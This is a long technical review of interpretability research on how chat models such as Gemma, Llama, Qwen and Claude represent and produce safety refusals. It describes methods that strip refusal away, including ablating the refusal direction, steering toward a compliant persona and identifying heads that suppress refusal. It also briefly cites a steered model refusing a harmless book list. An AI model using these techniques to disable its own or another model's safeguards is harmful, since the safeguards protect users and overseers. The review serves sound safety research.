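Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, worked backwards from the refusal direction in Gemma 2 2B. They measured how far the residual stream at layer 15 points along this direction, and then calculated which changes at layer 5 would increase that measure most. For each sparse-autoencoder feature they computed

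influence = feature direction · gradient of the refusal measure

The gradient gives how much the refusal measure responds to a small change in each number of the residual stream. A large positive influence means that adding the feature should make the model more likely to refuse. The researchers wrote three prompts that the model answers but nearly refuses. They expected prompts that already cause a refusal to be less useful, because the measure may be saturated and barely respond to a small change.

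One prompt asked how to run a laboratory experiment on a new bacterium. A feature for infectious disease was among the most influential, and when the researchers added it to the prompt's tokens, the model refused and mentioned a "potentially dangerous pathogen". Adding a feature for scams to a question about getting a client to pay made the model refuse to help defraud people. The wording of the prompts had not changed, so a representation of harm can be enough to cause a refusal. The match between the feature and the stated reason is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because the model may first select a refusal and then generate a justification that fits whatever feature the researchers added.

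Some features had a negative influence, including features for social gestures, greetings and farewells on a request to develop a strategy for hugging a person. These look like the benign features that both the default account and the mixed case require. But the influence score describes what would happen if a feature became more active, so a feature can have a large score without being active on the prompt. Only a benign-removal test could show whether these features hold back a refusal, and Lee and colleagues don't report one.

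Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, came closer to a harm-removal test on open models. For each of seven categories of harmful request, they identified a small set of features that affect refusal in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They treated the features common to all seven categories as refusal features and the rest as harm features. They then set the harm features to minus three times their original activity and measured the refusal features on the chat markers at the end of the prompt. As a control, they did the same with 100 times as many randomly chosen features.

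| Model | Fall in refusal features (harm / random) | Fall in the probability of "I" (harm / random) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48% / 5% | 0.71 / 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 19% | 0.37 / 0.04 |

The harm features clearly drive the refusal features, but they seem to account for much less than half of the refusal features' activity. Changing the harm features from their original activity to minus three times that activity removed about half of the refusal activity. If contributions simply add up, this changed the harm features' contribution by four times its original size, so the original contribution was only about an eighth of the refusal activity.

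On the default account, the other seven-eighths would come largely from the chat format. However, the researchers probably missed many harm features, because they considered only features close to the refusal direction and kept only a few of those. Some refusal-related features also stay inactive until others are suppressed, so they could make up for part of what an ablation removes. And contributions in a real network do not simply add up, so the figure of an eighth is only a rough guide.

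*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) describes a similar separation in a multilingual model. The signal of harm is clearest around layer 9, and the direction for harm is much the same in English and in several Indian languages. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is nearly perpendicular to this direction and is far larger in the late layers. When the researchers added the harm direction at layer 10, its effect faded before the output. In Gemma, by contrast, adding a single harm feature caused a refusal, but those prompts were already close to the border between compliance and refusal. An average direction for harm may also lack the specific content that later layers use.

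### Is the chat format enough?

In both of Claude's graphs, features for human–assistant dialogue contribute to the refusal, and ablating them stopped the stock apology about bleach and ammonia. This resembles the can't-answer circuit, where the chat format also makes the model more likely to decline. But these features could contribute to every refusal and still not be enough to cause one on their own.

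Suppose the harmful-request features activate only if their inputs total more than 5, with the chat format supplying 2 and the danger features supplying 4. For a question about making a bomb, the total is 6 and the model refuses. If a researcher removes either the danger features or the chat features, the total falls below 5 and the model does not refuse. For a soup recipe request, the total is only the 2 from the chat format, so the harmful-request features stay inactive even without benign features to suppress them. In the toy formula, the baseline is 2 − 5 = −3, as in the added-response account. The default account requires the chat format to supply more than 5 by itself and something else to cancel it on every ordinary request.

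Under both accounts, ablating the chat features should stop a refusal. The refusal also stopped when the researchers ablated the danger features and left the chat format in place, which is more informative. If this also happened under a gentler intervention, it would show that the chat format is a condition for refusal but not enough to cause it.

Harmful text alone may not be enough to trigger a refusal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tracked seven refusal-linked features in Gemma 2 while the model continued a harmful text, and the features stayed close to zero throughout. When the markers that open a new assistant turn were inserted, the features became strongly active on those markers, and the model switched to refusing.

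This is a single prompt, but it isolates the effect of the chat setting well, because the harmful text was already there before the markers. It can't show how the features respond to the same markers after harmless text. The start of an assistant's turn may just be where the network collects information from the prompt to decide how to reply. If so, the markers would activate the refusal features after harmful text but not after harmless text. The default account predicts that the markers push towards refusal in both cases.

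### Sentence form and persona

The grammatical form of a harmful request also affects whether a model refuses it. Klerings and colleagues took 100 harmful requests phrased as commands and rewrote each in seven other forms with the same meaning. They tested 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model answered more of the requests in at least one of the new forms than it did when they were commands, and each model's largest increase was between 15 and 71 percentage points.

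The models still seemed to represent the harm internally. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the models' internal activity to separate harmful from harmless commands, and it was about as accurate on the other forms. But its accuracy was only about 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing, so it might have missed a modest weakening of the harm signal.

To find out why the form mattered, Klerings and colleagues looked in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B for features that respond to grammar and influence the refusal direction. One such feature is active on commands, and when they added it to the 97 rewritten harmful requests that the model had answered, the model refused all of them. Adding randomly chosen features caused refusals in 18 percent of cases on average. For harmless requests that sound dangerous, adding the command feature turned 49 to 66 percent of answers into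 refusals, depending on the form. A separate experiment gave no evidence that phrasing an everyday request as a command causes a refusal.

The researchers describe this as a "soft AND-gate", meaning that refusal depends on both harm and the command form. When they suppressed the command feature on harmful commands, the model stopped refusing in only 23 percent of cases, and only 8 percent of the replies were harmful. Their conclusion that the command form is necessary for refusal therefore goes too far. The form appears to be one of several contributors, and a strong enough harm signal can trigger refusal without it.

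This fits the added-response account, in which several inputs combine to produce a refusal. The default account could also explain the result if questions activate benign features that suppress refusal and commands do not. The experiment does not rule this out, because the researchers focused on features that are more active on commands and make refusal more likely. The everyday commands do not rule it out either, because their harmless content might also suppress a default refusal.

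A model's persona, the character it adopts in a conversation, can also affect whether it refuses. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a direction for a compliant persona from two open models and added it at layer 20. On 313 harmful prompts, the refusal rate fell from 97.4 to 1.6 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 69.0 to 31.9 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. Over half of Llama's replies were incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful information, so some of the effect may come from disrupting the model generally.

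Zhong and Li next tried to restore refusal in Llama by also adding the refusal direction. Adding it at layer 14 barely helped (the model refused 2.6 percent of the prompts), but adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised refusals to 65.5 percent. They infer that the model still computes the refusal signal, but that the persona prevents later layers from using it.

They also removed the persona direction from the residual stream at different layers. Removing it at layer 20 restored refusals to 96.8 percent, which they treat as strong evidence for their explanation. But they had added the direction at that same layer, so removing it there largely undoes their own intervention. Removing it at layer 18 was bound to fail because the direction had not yet been added. The result at layer 22 is more useful. Removing the persona direction there restored refusals to 85.9 percent, while removing a random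 direction left them at 1.6 percent, so much of the persona's effect must occur after that layer. This doesn't show that personas normally act so late, because a persona that comes from an instruction in the prompt could affect earlier layers too.

The compliant persona suppresses refusals, as the default account says benign features do. But these experiments used harmful requests, where the harm itself may have caused the refusal. Testing whether removing benign features causes refusal would require ordinary requests.

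### What a graph of a refusal leaves out

Attribution graphs show only active features, so they are poorly suited to finding a refusal that the model suppresses during an ordinary request. The graph looks the same whether benign features are cancelling a push toward refusal from the chat format or there is no strong push to cancel. Lindsey and colleagues had the same problem when Claude began to answer an encoded harmful request, and the graph could not show why the refusal features had stayed inactive.

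If benign features normally suppress refusal, they must be inactive or too weak when the model refuses, so the graph of a refusal can't show what they do on other requests. Researchers could also miss this suppression in the global weights, because they use how often features are active together to separate meaningful connections from noise. A benign feature that reliably suppresses refusal would almost never be active at the same time as the refusal features, so this method could easily discard the connection.

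Sometimes the analysis does not even show where a refusal came from. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request whose words had scrambled letters and odd capitals. A harmful request in which the network recognises nothing would separate the two accounts, and this one comes close. The default account predicts a refusal. But almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the network may well have recognised the harm in a way that the transcoder did not capture.

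For knowledge refusals, Lindsey and colleagues could get around the problem by taking the can't-answer features from the Batkin graph and looking for them on the Jordan question. No published graph seems to do this for safety refusals by following the refusal features on an ordinary request that the model answers.

The closest comparison is the multiple-choice experiment, in which each question appears with and without a statement of harmful intent. On the plain questions, certain attention heads attend to the correct answer and carry it forward. Anthropic's researchers found that when the harmful statement is added, features that detect harm interact with a "refuse and redirect" feature, which is normally active when the assistant declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. This interaction reduces the heads' attention to the correct answer, and the model often chooses the wrong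 one. Steering against the refuse-and-redirect feature raised accuracy from 48.1 to 93 percent.

Here harm appears to interfere with an answering process that otherwise works, as the added-response account would suggest. But steering against the harm-detection feature on the correct answer, to remove the harm signal, did not consistently restore accuracy, perhaps because the model represents harm in many features across several layers. Choosing a wrong answer is also different from refusing. The researchers do not report whether anything suppresses the refuse-and-redirect feature on the plain questions, which the default account would predict.

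It would be better to compare the request for an advertisement for bleach and ammonia with the request for bleach alone. Researchers already know which features produce the refusal when the request includes both chemicals, and could add those features by hand to the graph for bleach alone. If the default account is right, they should find that the refusal features receive strong input from the chat format and that benign features cancel it. If the added-response account is right, the refusal features should receive too little input to become active, even after the researchers remove any inhibition.

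## The single refusal direction and what it leaves undecided

In Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma 2, harm features activate refusal features later in the computation. Arditi and colleagues had already described this refusal stage more simply. In each of 13 chat models, they found one direction in the residual stream that largely controls whether the model refuses. Much of the later work on the refusal mechanism starts from this direction, including the searches for harm features in open models.

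Researchers find the refusal direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, and this comparison gives the same result whether refusal is a suppressed default or an added response to harm. Adding the direction makes a model refuse and removing it (ablation) makes the model comply, which seems to favour the added-response account. But ablation suggests only that refusal requires a shift in the model's activations along this direction, not whether harm or the chat format causes that shift.

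### Finding the direction

Arditi and colleagues studied open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families. They gave each model 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the residual stream on the template tokens that follow the user's text. At that point the model has read the whole request but has not started its reply. They then averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

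r = mean of harmful activations − mean of harmless activations

This vector is called the difference of means. Each combination of layer and token position gives a different vector. The researchers kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated, provided that adding it caused refusals and ablating it barely affected responses to harmless requests.

They used r for two laboratory interventions. To cause refusal, they added it to the stream at the layer it came from, on every token:

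x′ = x + r

To prevent refusal, they ablated r̂, which is r scaled to length one, at every layer and on every token:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Ablating the refusal direction sharply reduced the models' refusals on a set of 100 harmful instructions, which ranged from disinformation to physical harm. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions, also from a set of 100. In an early trial of addition, Gemma 7B declined to list five books about machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical.

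So the direction was necessary for most refusals of these prompts, and adding it was usually enough to cause one. But Zhong and Li could barely restore refusal under a compliant persona when they added the direction at an early layer. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two interventions without treating the results as proof that the direction causes refusal.

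Arditi and colleagues do not claim to know what the refusal direction represents, and it could stand for harm or danger instead of refusal. They found that it also separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, so models seem to learn part of what it represents before any training to refuse.

### Why a contrast cannot reveal the baseline

The stream's position along the direction is a single number. Suppose that the chat format adds an amount c to it on every request, harm features add h on harmful requests, and benign features subtract g on harmless ones. The average positions are then

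harmful = c + h

harmless = c − g

and the difference between them is

(c + h) − (c − g) = h + g

The chat format's contribution cancels out, and the difference is 5 in all three cases of the toy example. On the default account, h is 0 and g is 5. On the added-response account, h is 5 and g is 0. In the mixed case, with a baseline of −1, h is 3 and g is 2.

Using more prompts doesn't solve this, because it only makes the estimate of h + g more precise. The name "refusal direction" doesn't settle the question either, because subtracting the averages in the opposite order would give a "compliance direction" of the same length. Researchers could then describe the same experiments as adding or removing compliance. In *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) treat answering as the absence of the behaviour because it seems intuitive, but acknowledge that this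 is a choice and that the analysis would also work the other way round.

Adding r to a harmless request has the same limitation. It raises the position by h + g, the distance from the average harmless request to the average harmful one. In the toy example, the score rises from −3 to +2 on either account, and the model refuses.

### What ablation rules out

Ablation sets the position along this direction to zero, whatever c, h and g are, so it removes the chat format's contribution along with the others. The reply then shows what the rest of the model does without information from this direction.

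Suppose the later layers produce a refusal if the position is above a threshold t. The toy score is then the position minus t, and the baseline has two parts:

baseline = c − t

Refusal is the default if the baseline is above zero, which can happen in two ways. If the threshold is below zero, the later layers produce a refusal even when nothing raises the position, and benign features have to lower it to prevent one. If the threshold is above zero, the chat format has to raise the position past it in every conversation, unless benign features lower it. The table compares these two possibilities with the added-response account. In every row, an ordinary request still scores −3 and a harmful one +2.

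| Account | Chat format (c) | Threshold (t) | Harmless position | Harmful position | Harmful request after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added response | 0 | +3 | 0 | +5 | Answers |
| Default, chat format provides the push | +5 | +3 | 0 | +5 | Answers |
| Default, no push needed | 0 | −2 | −5 | 0 | Refuses |

The models mostly answered harmful requests after ablation, so refusal seems to require a positive push along this direction rather than being a default that needs no push. Arditi and colleagues did not set out to test this inference. The result also doesn't rule out that the chat format provides the push by default, because ablation would remove that push too.

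The positions of requests along the refusal direction support the same conclusion. Arditi and colleagues observed that most harmless requests lie close to zero, while harmful ones lie well above it. If refusal needed no push, harmless requests should lie well below zero.

A default refusal could be suppressed without leaving a trace on the refusal direction. Benign features could switch off the features that write to the direction, and an inactive feature writes nothing. Known-answer features do something similar in Claude when they inhibit the can't-answer features. So the fact that harmless requests sit at zero on the direction doesn't by itself favour the added-response account. It would favour that account if benign features had to cancel a constant push towards refusal, because matching the push almost exactly would be a strange coincidence.

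The way the researchers chose the direction also partly determines the result. They rejected candidates if ablating them noticeably changed the model's predictions on harmless requests. If there is a direction along which benign features suppress refusal, ablating it would turn answers to harmless requests into refusals, so it would fail this check. The search could have missed such a direction in all 13 models.

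A more recent experiment seems to avoid this problem. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) takes a direction from a layer where harmful and harmless requests separate cleanly. Ablating it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68 to 20 percent, while refusals of benign requests stayed at 0 percent. If refusal were the default, and benign features prevented it only by lowering activation along this direction, the ablation should have made the model refuse some benign requests.

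The model still refused 20 percent of the harmful requests. These refusals could come from a default that does not depend on this direction or from harm signals on other directions, so they do not favour either account.

Like any test that removes harm, ablating the refusal direction could make a model answer even if refusal is its default. If the refusal direction works by keeping benign features on another direction inactive, ablating it would let those features become active and suppress refusal. Ablating both directions together would show whether this happens.

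### Does the chat format provide the push?

If the chat format pushes towards refusal in every conversation, the push should appear on harmless prompts too, unless benign features switch it off. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the outputs of individual attention and MLP layers lie along the refusal direction in four open models. On harmless prompts, the attention layers tended to write perpendicular to the direction or against it. This counts against a constant push from attention, although benign features suppressing a refusal would also write against the direction. A push from anywhere else would make refusal the default only if it exceeded the threshold for refusing.

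Zhong and Li provide further evidence that seems to count against the idea that being an assistant pushes a model directly towards refusal. They measured the cosine of the angle between the refusal direction and the "assistant axis", which is the difference between the average activations on prompts that elicit the model's usual assistant persona and on prompts that disrupt it. The cosine is 1 if the two directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite, so a direct push towards refusal should make it positive. It was −0.118 in Llama 3.1 8B and −0.060 in Qwen2.5 7B.

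The assistant axis is also a difference of means. If both kinds of prompt use the same chat template, anything the template adds to every prompt cancels out, just as c does in the refusal direction. The small cosines are therefore evidence against a push from the assistant persona, but they provide little evidence about a push from the chat format. An earlier layer could also turn a signal on the assistant axis into a push towards refusal in a later layer, which comparing angles would not detect.

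Results on the template tokens are also ambiguous. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, Yeo and colleagues found that refusal features are most active on the closing tokens of the template, after a harmful request. When they left out these tokens, the features' activity dropped sharply and refusals fell considerably. They attribute the fall in refusals to the unfamiliar input format, though it could also mean that the chat format drives the refusals. They suggest that harmful words earlier in the prompt supply the signal, which becomes active on the template tokens.

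Measuring the same tokens after harmless requests would only partly test this, because low activity could mean either that the chat format does not push the model toward refusal or that benign features have already suppressed that effect.

### Is zero the right reference point?

Ablation sets every request's position on the refusal direction to zero, so interpreting the effect requires knowing where requests normally lie. Marshall and colleagues argue that earlier methods treat zero as a meaningful default without justification. A network's activations can lie far from zero, and zero need not mean that a behaviour is absent, just as zero degrees Celsius does not mean that there is no heat.

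Suppose the average harmless request lies at +10, the average harmful one at +15, and the model refuses above +13. The difference of means is still 5. Ablation moves the average harmful request from +15 to 0, three times the distance to the harmless average. The model might then answer, but it might also fail in some way unrelated to refusal.

Their correction is to move the request to the harmless average instead. If m is the average harmless activation, the new formula is

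x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂ + (m · r̂) r̂ + αr

The first part is ordinary ablation. The next term restores the average harmless request's component along the direction, and the last adds a chosen multiple of r. Setting α = 0 puts the request at the average harmless position along the direction, and α = 1 puts it at the average harmful position. The method is called affine because its scale has a constant offset as well as a slope.

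Marshall and colleagues tested the affine method on ten models, including Llama 3 70B, by changing the stream at one layer near the middle of each network. On Llama 3 8B, they compared it with adding αr. At α = 0, addition changes nothing, so the model refused a request for help with a cyberattack but answered a question about changing careers. With the affine method, it answered both at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. Control over the wider set of prompts was imperfect, and for this model it worked best with α at about −0.5 and 1.5. The rest of a request's content therefore still has some influence on whether the model refuses, even after the request's position on the direction is fixed.

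The correction made the biggest difference in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer. Ordinary ablation to zero made the model produce meaningless strings of characters, whereas the affine method at α = 0 gave coherent text. After inspecting the activations, the researchers concluded that ordinary ablation was too strong an intervention in this network. A nonsensical reply is neither an answer nor a refusal, so this model's default can't be determined by ordinary ablation.

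This objection affects the 13 transformers less because their harmless requests mostly lie near zero, so ablation and the affine correction move a harmful request to roughly the same place. For these models, it still seems reasonable to infer that refusal needs a push, though this may not apply at every layer of every model. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) reports that in Qwen3-14B, harmless instructions lie above zero in the middle layers and below zero in the final ones. Some later methods, such as *COSMIC* (2025), choose a reference vector as well as a direction.

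The affine correction is a better way to control refusal, but it cannot reveal the default, because the harmless average already includes the effect of any benign features that suppress refusal. In the table's example of a default that needs no push, harmless requests lie at −5 and harmful ones at 0. Ablation leaves the harmful request at 0, and the model refuses, which reveals the default. The affine correction moves the request to −5, and the model answers, as it would in the table's other two cases. The result therefore fits every version of both accounts.

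### A neutral request on the refusal direction

The affine scale could nevertheless be useful for a neutral-request test. Instead of changing the activations, a researcher could measure where a neutral request lies between the two averages:

position = ((x − m) · r) / (r · r)

This position is 0 for the average harmless request and 1 for the average harmful one. On the default account, a neutral request should lie near 1 because nothing in it suppresses refusal, whereas on the added-response account it should lie near 0. In the toy example's mixed case, the baseline of −1 is two-fifths of the way from −3 to +2, so the position should be 0.4.

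These predictions hold even if benign features work by switching off the source of the push, a mechanism that ablation cannot detect. They also don't depend on whether zero is a meaningful reference point, because both ends of the scale come from real requests. But the test assumes that the direction carries the whole default. If part of the default lies elsewhere, a neutral request could be low on the scale even in a model that refuses by default.

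No one seems to have published a measurement of this kind for neutral, empty or content-free prompts. Arditi and colleagues measured only harmful and harmless prompts, and the harmless ones were recognisable everyday tasks, so any benign features would have been active.

The benchmark in *Silenced Biases* (2025) asks models which of ten groups, such as nationalities or religions, is most likely to fit a description. Some of the descriptions are deliberately neutral, such as a person who drinks water. But the study uses the refusal direction to make models answer, and does not report where the neutral prompts lie along it. Asking a model to single out a religion or nationality is also not a neutral request, even if the description is harmless.

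A better set might include requests with the content removed, such as "Please help me with this", requests built around invented words, and random combinations of ordinary words. Each kind has a problem. For example, a request with missing content may prompt the model to ask for clarification, and random words may be so unfamiliar that the position of their activations means little. The result would be more convincing if the activations for all three kinds, measured at the same layer and template token as the averages, lay in roughly the same place.

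Researchers should also record the model's replies, because a request's position does not always match whether the model refuses it. In a plot of activations in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, harmless requests that the model wrongly refused lay among those it answered. A neutral request might likewise lie near 0 and still be refused, which would suggest a default to refuse that is carried outside the measured direction. If a neutral request lay near 1 but was answered, the chat format might be moving it toward refusal while something elsewhere in the network prevents the refusal.

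## Model components that push towards or against refusal

If refusal is the default, something must suppress it whenever a chat model answers an ordinary request. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known names and answers suppress the refusals the model gives when it doesn't know the answer. Researchers have also found components that suppress safety refusals, but mostly on harmful requests, where a competing task seems to cause the suppression. The best candidate for suppressing safety refusals on ordinary requests is a group of attention layers in open models, but no published experiment seems to show whether benign content activates them.

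### Which components write the refusal direction

Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so researchers can trace a request's position on the refusal direction back to the components that produced it. Siu and colleagues did this for four open models with roughly 2 to 24 billion parameters, taking each model's refusal direction from the layer where ablating it worked best. They treated each earlier attention layer, each earlier MLP, and the initial token vectors as separate components.

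They ablated the direction from each component's output before that output joined the stream, rather than from the stream. They started with all the components and exempted them one by one, always choosing the exemption that made the least difference. They stopped when another exemption would have made the share of harmful requests that the model answered fall by more than five percentage points. The table shows how many components were left, and compares the effect of ablating the direction from their outputs with the effect of ablating it from the stream.

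| Model | Earlier components | Components left | Share left | Effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 27 | 13 | 48.1% | 88.3% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 29 | 11 | 37.9% | 96.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 | 10 | 28.6% | 100.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 39 | 11 | 28.2% | 90.9% |

Between 28 and 48 percent of the earlier components were therefore enough to reproduce nearly all of the effect. Ablating the direction from only the exempted components did almost nothing in Gemma and Phi but had some effect in Mistral and Qwen, which seem to carry the signal more redundantly. The search doesn't find a unique set, since breaking ties at random produced slightly different sets that shared 8 to 12 components.

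They also scored how much each component contributes to the refusal direction r:

contribution = (mean output on harmful prompts − mean output on harmless prompts) · r / (r · r)

The contributions of all earlier components add up to 1, and those of the selected components add up to between 0.50 and 0.63. Attention layers have the largest individual scores, while MLPs have smaller scores spread over more layers. Two of Qwen's MLPs have negative scores, and Siu and colleagues describe them as writing against the refusal direction.

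You can't tell from the score whether a component pushes towards or against refusal, because it only measures the difference between the component's contributions on harmful and harmless prompts. An MLP that adds 3 along the direction on harmful prompts and 4 on harmless ones has a negative score, even though it pushes towards refusal on both. The score is positive for an attention layer that adds nothing on harmful prompts and subtracts 4 on harmless ones, which only pushes against refusal. If the default account is right, the components that suppress refusal on ordinary requests should behave like this attention layer and have positive scores.

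### A constant push that attention may cancel

Finding such components requires measuring harmless prompts separately. Siu and colleagues also did this, measuring how closely each component's output aligns with the refusal direction on each kind of prompt. The MLPs mostly point towards refusal, about as much on harmless prompts as on harmful ones. The attention layers change more. Their outputs tend to be perpendicular to the refusal direction or against it on harmless prompts, but several point towards refusal on harmful ones, most visibly in Phi and Qwen. The researchers suggest that the MLPs supply a "tonic refusal signal", which is present whatever the request, and that attention adjusts the total according to the content.

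This is the closest anyone has come to finding the default account's mechanism for safety refusals. Suppose the MLPs add 5 to the position of every request, the attention layers subtract 5 only from harmless ones, and the model refuses any request above 3. Harmless requests then lie at 0 and harmful ones at 5.

Whether refusal is the default depends on what the attention layers do with a neutral request. If they subtract 5 only when they detect benign content, the request stays at 5 and the model refuses. If they subtract 5 unless they detect harm, the request ends at 0 and the model answers. In the second case, the constant push and its cancellation are both part of the baseline, and refusal is an added response. Siu and colleagues used only clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts, so their measurements fit both possibilities.

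The constant push could also be too weak to cause a refusal even if nothing cancelled it. Alignment measures only angle, so it doesn't show how much a component adds. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan measured the amounts in Gemma 2B, an older model than Gemma 2 2B, using a small set of paired harmful and harmless instructions, such as writing a manual for assembling a bomb and writing one for assembling a table. At layer 10, the harmless instructions were at about 4 along the refusal direction and the harmful ones at about 11. When Tan set the position by hand, clear refusals began at around 6.

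Harmless instructions in this model are therefore on the refusal side of zero, but not far enough for the model to refuse. If the 4 is a constant push that nothing has reduced, the baseline is 4 − 6 = −2 and the model answers by default. But if benign content has already subtracted 3, the baseline is 7 − 6 = +1 and the model refuses by default. The components' roles also differ in Gemma 2B, where MLPs in the middle layers write most of the difference between harmful and harmless instructions and attention contributes little.

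*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* records a drop for harmless instructions in Qwen3-14B, from above zero in the middle layers to below zero in the final ones. We would expect this drop if a push towards refusal came first and benign content cancelled it later. However, the same pattern would appear if the average position of all requests drifted from layer to layer.

### Refusal suppression heads in reasoning models

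Some reasoning models seem to be heading for a refusal and then give a harmful reply. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would refuse, and applied it to each token of the model's reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, this refusal score rose as the model reasoned about a harmful request, levelled off, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

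To find the cause, the researchers passed each attention head's output at these markers through the classifier separately. A small fraction of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, strongly lowered the refusal score, and the researchers called these refusal suppression heads. Ablating the 3 percent of heads with the strongest effect brought harmful replies below 10 percent. Without ablation, two of the models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful replies to 31 to 32 percent of the requests in one benchmark. Ablating 10 percent of heads more than doubled the refusal score, but the researchers did not judge the replies at that level because removing so many heads can make the text incoherent.

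The classifier may be measuring harm as well as refusal. It learned from refusals of harmful requests and answers from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to separate the two kinds of request. The drop in harmful replies is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the classifier learned. A garbled reply would also count as harmless, but Yin and colleagues rescaled the activity after each ablation to make garbled text less likely.

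Benign content probably doesn't trigger these heads, because the requests were harmful and the closing markers are the same every time. The heads must be responding to something earlier in the text. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and the models refused more often, so the reasoning itself appears to be part of the cause. The model may have already worked out much of its answer by the time it reaches the markers, and this work may compete with the refusal.

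The heads might also suppress refusal on ordinary requests. Yin and colleagues observed the sharp drop in refusal score on harmful requests but not on benign ones. This may not rule out suppression on benign requests, because the score should already be low there and may have little room to fall even if the heads are active. Their ablation experiments used harmful requests. If the same ablation made a model refuse ordinary ones, it would be the first direct evidence that safety refusal is a suppressed default.

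Other heads in reasoning models support refusal, and some of them take input from the prompt template. When users turn reasoning off, some models' templates still include an empty reasoning section. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identifies heads that attend strongly to this empty section when the request is harmful. Removing these heads weakened refusal more than removing random heads did.

The default account predicts that the format contributes to refusal, and an empty section has no content of its own. However, the section comes after the request, so earlier layers could have copied information about harm into it. The most influential of these heads are in the lower layers, which leaves less opportunity for this copying but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also chose the heads for their behaviour on harmful requests, so the result can't show whether the heads push towards refusal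 on every request.

### When the model has to answer with one letter

An instruction about the form of the answer can also suppress refusal. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and on open-ended versions without the four answer options. The model often refused the open-ended versions but almost never refused the multiple-choice ones, even for questions it refused most of the time in open-ended form. It chose the correct letter about as often on those questions as on the others.

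The multiple-choice version differs from the open-ended version in several ways, so the researchers added the parts of the multiple-choice version separately. They used 154 questions that Llama mostly refused in the open-ended version but answered correctly in the multiple-choice version. They measured refusal as the probability that the reply begins with "I", the first word of 99.5 percent of Llama's refusals on this benchmark and only 1.7 percent of its other replies.

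| Added to the question and its options | Probability of "I" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.5 |
| A sentence presenting it as multiple choice | 0.34 to 0.52 |
| That sentence and an instruction to reply with one letter | about 0.05 |

The effect was the same for three different wordings, and whether the instructions were in the system message or the user's message. This makes it fairly clear that a competing task is responsible. If the harmless setting of an exam suppressed refusal, presenting the question as multiple choice should have had a large effect by itself, but most of the refusal remained. Refusal largely disappeared only when the model had to produce a letter, even though the hazardous content was the same throughout.

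To find the components responsible, Epifantsev and colleagues then ranked attention heads by how strongly each promotes the four answer letters, and ablated the top ten. The probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.64 or 0.65, and the probability of "I" rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Ablating ten random heads from the same layers had little effect.

Some of this increase is automatic, because the probabilities of all tokens add up to 1. If the probability lost by the correct letter had gone to the other tokens in proportion to what they already had, "I" would have risen from 0.0075 to about 0.0075 × 0.355 / 0.23 = 0.012. This calculation is approximate because the heads also promote the incorrect letters, but the actual increase was much larger, so the heads seem to compete with refusal. Still, refusal recovered to just a tenth of the probability it has without the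 instruction, and in Qwen3-8B it did not recover at all, even though the instruction had a similar effect on that model.

In Llama, these heads seem to be only part of the explanation. On questions that the model mostly refuses, the cosine between the layer 11 activity and the refusal direction is about 0.11 to 0.12 in the open-ended version but below 0.04 in the multiple-choice version, close to the 0.03 of a benign request. The model selects a letter only at layers 15 to 18, and the ablated heads are mostly in layers 24 to 31, so neither can have caused the difference at layer 11. Something earlier must keep the refusal signal low in the multiple-choice version, unless the cosines differ because that prompt contains more text unrelated to refusal.

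In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a statement of harmful intent also made the model worse at choosing the correct answer, so refusal can evidently disrupt a task as well as be suppressed by one. But neither result shows whether a model starts out inclined to refuse or comply when a request is neutral, because harm could have caused the refusal in both experiments.

### The search for a compact circuit

A benign-removal test would be easier if a few components produced refusal and a few others suppressed it. Tan looked for such a circuit in Gemma 2B and called the outcome "a largely negative result". Tan used activation patching, which replaces part of the model's activity on one prompt with the corresponding activity from another. Replacing the output of a single attention layer or MLP on a harmful instruction with its output on the harmless counterpart barely changed the model's tendency to refuse.

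Tan's two reasons are that many components each contribute a little and that the network repairs itself. After Tan ablated the refusal direction at layer 5, later layers restored the position to nearly its original value. Removing one component can therefore make it seem unimportant when others have compensated for its loss.

Groups of components had larger effects. Eight attention heads in the middle layers carry information from the harmful word to the end of the prompt, and replacing their outputs removed about 90 percent of the difference in refusal between the harmful and harmless instructions. But when Tan replaced the same heads' outputs on more varied prompts, the model refused as often as before. The heads seem to matter mainly for short instructions of one form.

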